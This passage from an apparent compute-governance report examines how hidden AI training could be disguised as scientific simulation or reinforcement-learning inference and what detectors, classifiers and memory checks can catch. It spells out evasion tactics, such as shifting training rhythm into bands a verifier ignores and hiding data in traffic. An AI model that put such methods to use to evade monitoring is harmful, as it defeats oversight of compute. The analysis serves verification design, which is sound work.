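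The power controller is probably the smallest worry at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues saw an oscillation of this kind on an A100, caused by the card's own power management. But the controllers of separate cards oscillate independently, so across many cards their power swings mostly cancel, as those of ordinary inference do. The oscillation matters more for a meter on a single card or server.

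### Scientific computing as cover

Scientific programs vary more than inference does. Sparse matrix calculations, common in engineering, perform little arithmetic for each byte they fetch, so they fall on the sloping part of the roofline, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Dense matrix calculations use the same basic operation as AI. A genuine climate model that advances by about one time step a second would probably trigger the facility tracker.

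On single chips, classifiers have separated scientific programs from training fairly well. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings included Fourier transforms and sparse matrix multiplication, but each recording repeated a single operation and lacked the changing phases of a full simulation. The first version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, fitted only to ordinary workloads, caught just 18 to 27 percent of training that imitated Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining. Once the classifier was fitted to other disguises, such training rarely escaped it.

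None of these experiments measured the compute overhead of the imitation. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded slowdowns, but all four of their disguises imitate inference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a non-AI program, but only as an innocent workload.

Chip specifications give a rough estimate of how much slower training would be if it had to use the number format of a scientific simulation. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers for accuracy, while training commonly uses 16 bits or fewer. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 34 trillion operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic and almost 1,000 trillion in 16-bit. Training in the 64-bit format would therefore be nearly 30 times slower, a far larger slowdown than any measured for disguised inference. This slowdown applies only if the verifier can check the number format and the declared simulation needs 64 bits, which many simulations do not.

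An exemption for science is also hard to define. Weather services and biology laboratories train their own neural networks, so some scientific computing is training, and whether the rule should permit it cannot be settled by measurement.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models after pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is physically inference, so a detector that labels it as inference is correct. A developer hiding the training would need to disguise only the backward pass and the optimizer update.

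In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal post based on about a week's research, Clymer says that a large fraction of reinforcement learning is inference. His worked example assumes, rather than measures, a share of 95 percent. The share depends on the run. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of generating it, so if a run trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. But generation takes a larger share of chip time because memory access slows decoding. If decoding takes ten times as long per operation as training, generation occupies 77 percent of the chip time. If the run also trains on only one in four of the tokens it generates, the share rises to 93 percent.

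Let a be the share of the chip time that goes to generation, and let M be the compute multiplier for disguising the rest. The multiplier for the whole run is

a + (1 − a) · M

With the highest multiplier Gargiulo and Kulp measured, 3.26, the whole run would take 2.7 times the normal compute if generation took a quarter of the chip time, 1.5 times if it took 77 percent and 1.2 times if it took 93 percent. These figures may be too high, because the multiplier comes from a disguise that added unneeded inference, and a reinforcement-learning run already contains useful inference.

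The two parts of the run still have to communicate. The chips that generate attempts need the latest weights, and the attempts have to reach the chips that train on them. According to Clymer, developers currently update the generating model every few minutes. At a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, sending even a 3-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours. The generating model also keeps changing, so a verifier who reran a sample on the declared model would get different answers. The fingerprints of weights in memory that Shavit proposed would also show the changes.

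Clymer still expects current prototypes for verifying inference to slow reinforcement learning very little. He names three stricter checks and thinks that any one would probably be enough against present algorithms:

- Accounting for more than 95 percent of the computing on the monitored servers.
- Wiping the servers' memory every few minutes.
- Rerunning answers precisely enough that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

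The second is far from practical if Amodo Design is right that wiping a current server tray once takes about 43 minutes. In a later note, Clymer wrote that versions of the other two are probably workable. A verifier can't yet rely on any of the three, so the low overhead of hiding reinforcement learning leaves a more serious gap than one would expect from the pretraining figures.

### The precedent of hidden cryptocurrency mining

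Security researchers have faced a similar problem with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining repeats one puzzle algorithm as fast as possible, and a miner's expected income is proportional to its speed. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a processor's hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which count events such as memory misses. On two laptops, they compared mining 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary tasks, including video encoding, games and a molecular simulation. The classifier was nearly perfect with recordings as short as five seconds.

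They argued that evasion would cut into the miner's profit. A miner who runs more slowly earns less. Running other calculations to hide the pattern also takes computing time away from mining, and the miner has to find calculations that change the right counters. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to the throughput penalty of disguised training.

However, Gangwal and colleagues did not measure the loss. They assumed that the attacker would refuse to give up any speed. This is doubtful, since their own survey of the problem describes some cryptojackers that stop mining whenever the victim is using the computer. Cryptojackers pay for neither the machine nor the electricity, so they still profit at half speed.

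An operator hiding training pays for its chips, so the overhead should deter it more than a miner who doesn't pay for the hardware. But running at half speed only delays the operator's model, whereas the miner permanently loses half its income. Whether the delay deters the operator depends on how much it gains by finishing early.

The experiment also didn't test overlap, since none of the 11 ordinary tasks consisted mainly of the kind of cryptographic calculation that mining repeats. An office computer that encrypts or checks files all day would have been a harder test. It would pose the same difficulty for detecting mining that prefill servers and batch jobs would pose for a verifier of training.

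### Tolerating look-alikes or flagging them

Kimpson and colleagues point out that if two loads produce power traces with the same distribution, any detector that uses only the trace will flag both equally often. This sets a limit on what the verifier can achieve. Suppose a share w of the permitted windows at a site is indistinguishable from training on some channel. A detector that flags a share d of training windows flags the same share of the look-alikes, so its false-alarm rate f satisfies

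f ≥ w · d

At a chat service where 1 percent of permitted windows look like training, a verifier could in principle catch 95 percent of training windows with a false-alarm rate just under 1 percent. At a site that spends half its time on synchronized batch inference, catching 95 percent would mean flagging nearly half of the permitted work. If the verifier limited false alarms to 1 percent at that site, it would catch at most 2 percent of training windows, and an operator could hide ordinary training from that detector without using extra compute.

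Lists of known exceptions have the same weakness. Physicists who search for gravitational waves catalogue the frequencies at which their instruments produce false signals, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each facility. But an operator who knows the list could shift its training rhythm to a frequency the verifier ignores. The oscillation measured on the A100 spans 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, so excluding that band would remove a tenth of the tracker's search range.

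A second type of measurement helps distinguish a permitted workload from training if the two differ on that measurement. Prefill can match training's arithmetic intensity, but it has no optimizer update for a current probe to detect. Batch inference may have a regular power rhythm, but the copies of the model exchange no gradients. A large simulation can resemble training in both power rhythm and network traffic, so the verifier may have to rerun part of the declared program to rule out training. A workload that runs complete training steps but discards the updates would look like training on every power meter, and only a check on whether the stored weights had changed could distinguish the two.

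Each added check requires more from compliant operators, such as access to their cables or to samples of their work. The verifier could reduce the number of checks by requiring operators to run permitted jobs that resemble training on separate, declared chips, then applying a strict threshold to all other chips. An honest company would then have to stop running batch jobs on its customer-facing chips during quiet hours, a common way to keep expensive hardware busy.
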